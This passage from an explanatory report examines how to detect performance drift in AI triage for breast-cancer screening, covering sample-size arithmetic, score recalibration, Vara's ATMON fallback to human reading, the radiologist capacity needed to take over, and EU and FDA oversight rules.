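The most direct check is whether the AI still detects cancers, but screening finds so few that this takes a long time. To compare two periods with an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 cancers per period. At PRAIM's rate of 6.2 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, each period would need about 32,000 examinations.

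| Change | Examinations needed per period | Time at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate rises from 6.3% to 10.9% | 580 | Just over a week |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% | 2,700 | 5–6 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 32,000 | About 15 months |

A site could therefore detect a disastrous failure fairly soon, but many women could miss an early diagnosis before it detected a moderate one. If the site already knew its normal sensitivity precisely, it would need only about 86 cancers after the change, or about 14,000 examinations. Pooling data from several sites would be faster still, provided they all changed in the same way.

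Changes that affect only some women take even longer to detect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking the AI's accuracy in a subgroup, such as an ethnic group, requires 150–200 cancers in that subgroup. Their two London services found 73 cancers across all women during the deployment.

Autonomous triage makes the problem worse. When radiologists read every examination, they may find a cancer that the AI scored low, and the site can count it as a miss by the AI. If nobody reads the examinations that the AI clears, screening can't find the cancers among them. The triage step would appear to have perfect sensitivity until interval cancers came to light, which can take two or three years.

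A programme could send a random sample of cleared examinations to radiologists, but they would find very few cancers. In a programme with 25,000 examinations a year, the AI would clear about 14,000, and a 5% sample would be about 700. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal. At that rate, the yearly sample would contain a detectable cancer about once every eight years.

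### Correcting the scores automatically

Because outcomes come so late, some researchers try to correct the AI without them. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that matches each new score to the old score with the same rank. If 90% of women used to score below 0.5 and 90% now score below 0.7, the software converts a score of 0.7 to 0.5 and keeps the threshold the same. The method needs no diagnoses, and about 250 examinations from a new scanner were enough. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company whose AI was used in GEMINI.

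The team tested a mammography model on three makes of scanner that were not in its training data. On one, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two, the index hardly changed (0.60 to 0.59 on one, and 0.64 before and after on the other), but the correction largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. In simulations, it also adapted quickly to an update that sharpened the images.

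The method depends on the women being screened now being much like those screened before. If a programme starts inviting an older age group with more cancer, scores should rise, and forcing them back to the old pattern would hide some of those cancers. The method also can't help if the AI has become worse at ranking images. Before using it, staff need to know whether the machines or the mix of women has changed, so it works best together with the scanner records.

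### Returning a site to full human reading

ATMON, the monitoring system behind Vara's certificate, returns a site to full human reading when signals leave set limits. It also sets and monitors each site's operating point, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara says ATMON also tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and rates of recall and cancer detection. The company has tracked every clinical case since 2019 and is offering ATMON to all its customers, including those who don't use autonomous triage.

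This combination makes sense because hardware records and recall rates can reveal a problem long before cancer counts do. How much protection it offers depends on where the limits are set, how often sites cross them and how many real shifts go unnoticed. Vara does not appear to have published those figures.

The fallback also needs enough radiologists. If the AI had been clearing 56.7% of examinations, radiologists would have been reading 433 of every 1,000. Returning to all 1,000 would immediately multiply the number of readings by about 2.3. If the programme had also switched to one reader for the remaining examinations and now needed two for all of them, readings would rise from 433 to 2,000, about 4.6 times as many.

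Hours would increase by less, about 75% for one reader at the speeds measured in PRAIM, though probably by more than that if staff no longer trusted the AI's "normal" tags.

For a single site with 500 examinations a week and two readers for each, this means about six extra hours of reading a week, which colleagues elsewhere could probably cover. Covering the extra reading would be much harder if many sites lost the AI at once, for example after a faulty update to the AI or to a common scanner. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If it had been clearing 56.7% of those and two radiologists then had to read each cleared screening, the extra reading would take roughly 3,000 hours a month.

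Programmes that are short of radiologists are unlikely to keep many in reserve. If a site kept only enough staff for the examinations the AI left them, about 570 women would be waiting after two weeks. Unlike emergency CT, screening can tolerate some delay, and in the London deployment the first human reading already came about two days after the mammogram. But even if the repaired AI then cleared its usual share of the backlog, about 245 examinations would remain for radiologists who had no spare time to read them.

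Vara compares its system to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take over. Pilots, however, are already in the cockpit and practise for failures, whereas radiologists might be out of practice with normal mammograms by the time they had to take over. A programme could have radiologists read every examination for a few days each month, which would keep them in practice and show whether the site had enough of them to take over.

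Switching back also requires software that shows staff which patients need a human reader. When Kelly and colleagues studied NHS services, the national screening system could not record AI results automatically, and eight of the nine services they asked used paper to manage the reading process.

### What the rules require

Venugopal and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who checks the AI's result on each case, from a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and steps in when something goes wrong. They recommend on-the-loop supervision as a practical compromise for medical imaging. Autonomous triage relies on this supervision for every examination the AI clears.

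The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, override their results and stop them, but these duties do not yet apply to imaging AI. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force in July 2026, delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to a European Parliament summary and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

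The eventual duties could also be lighter than the Act suggests. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that further legislation may limit specific requirements where the law on a product, such as a medical device, already gives equal protection. Vara presents ATMON as its way of meeting the AI Act's human oversight requirement, so it has acted before it had to. For now, the main obligations come from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which Vara holds its certificate. That regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale but doesn't specify how many radiologists a screening programme must keep available.

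In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A company can describe planned changes to its AI in advance and then make them without a new application each time, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The guidance is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

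In a second document, which covers the whole life of an AI device, the FDA expects developers to monitor for drift after sale, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The document still appears to be a draft, and an FDA agenda lists the final version among the agency's lower-priority publications. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure AI performance in clinical use, including what part human experts should play, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

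Kelly and colleagues want regulators to support change control plans because they could make it easier to reset a threshold after a shift. But these plans cover changes the AI company makes. When a scanner manufacturer updates its software or a hospital changes the X-ray dose, the AI company may not know unless someone tells it or its own monitoring detects the change. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore assign joint responsibility to AI suppliers, scanner manufacturers, screening units and the medical physicists who test the machines.
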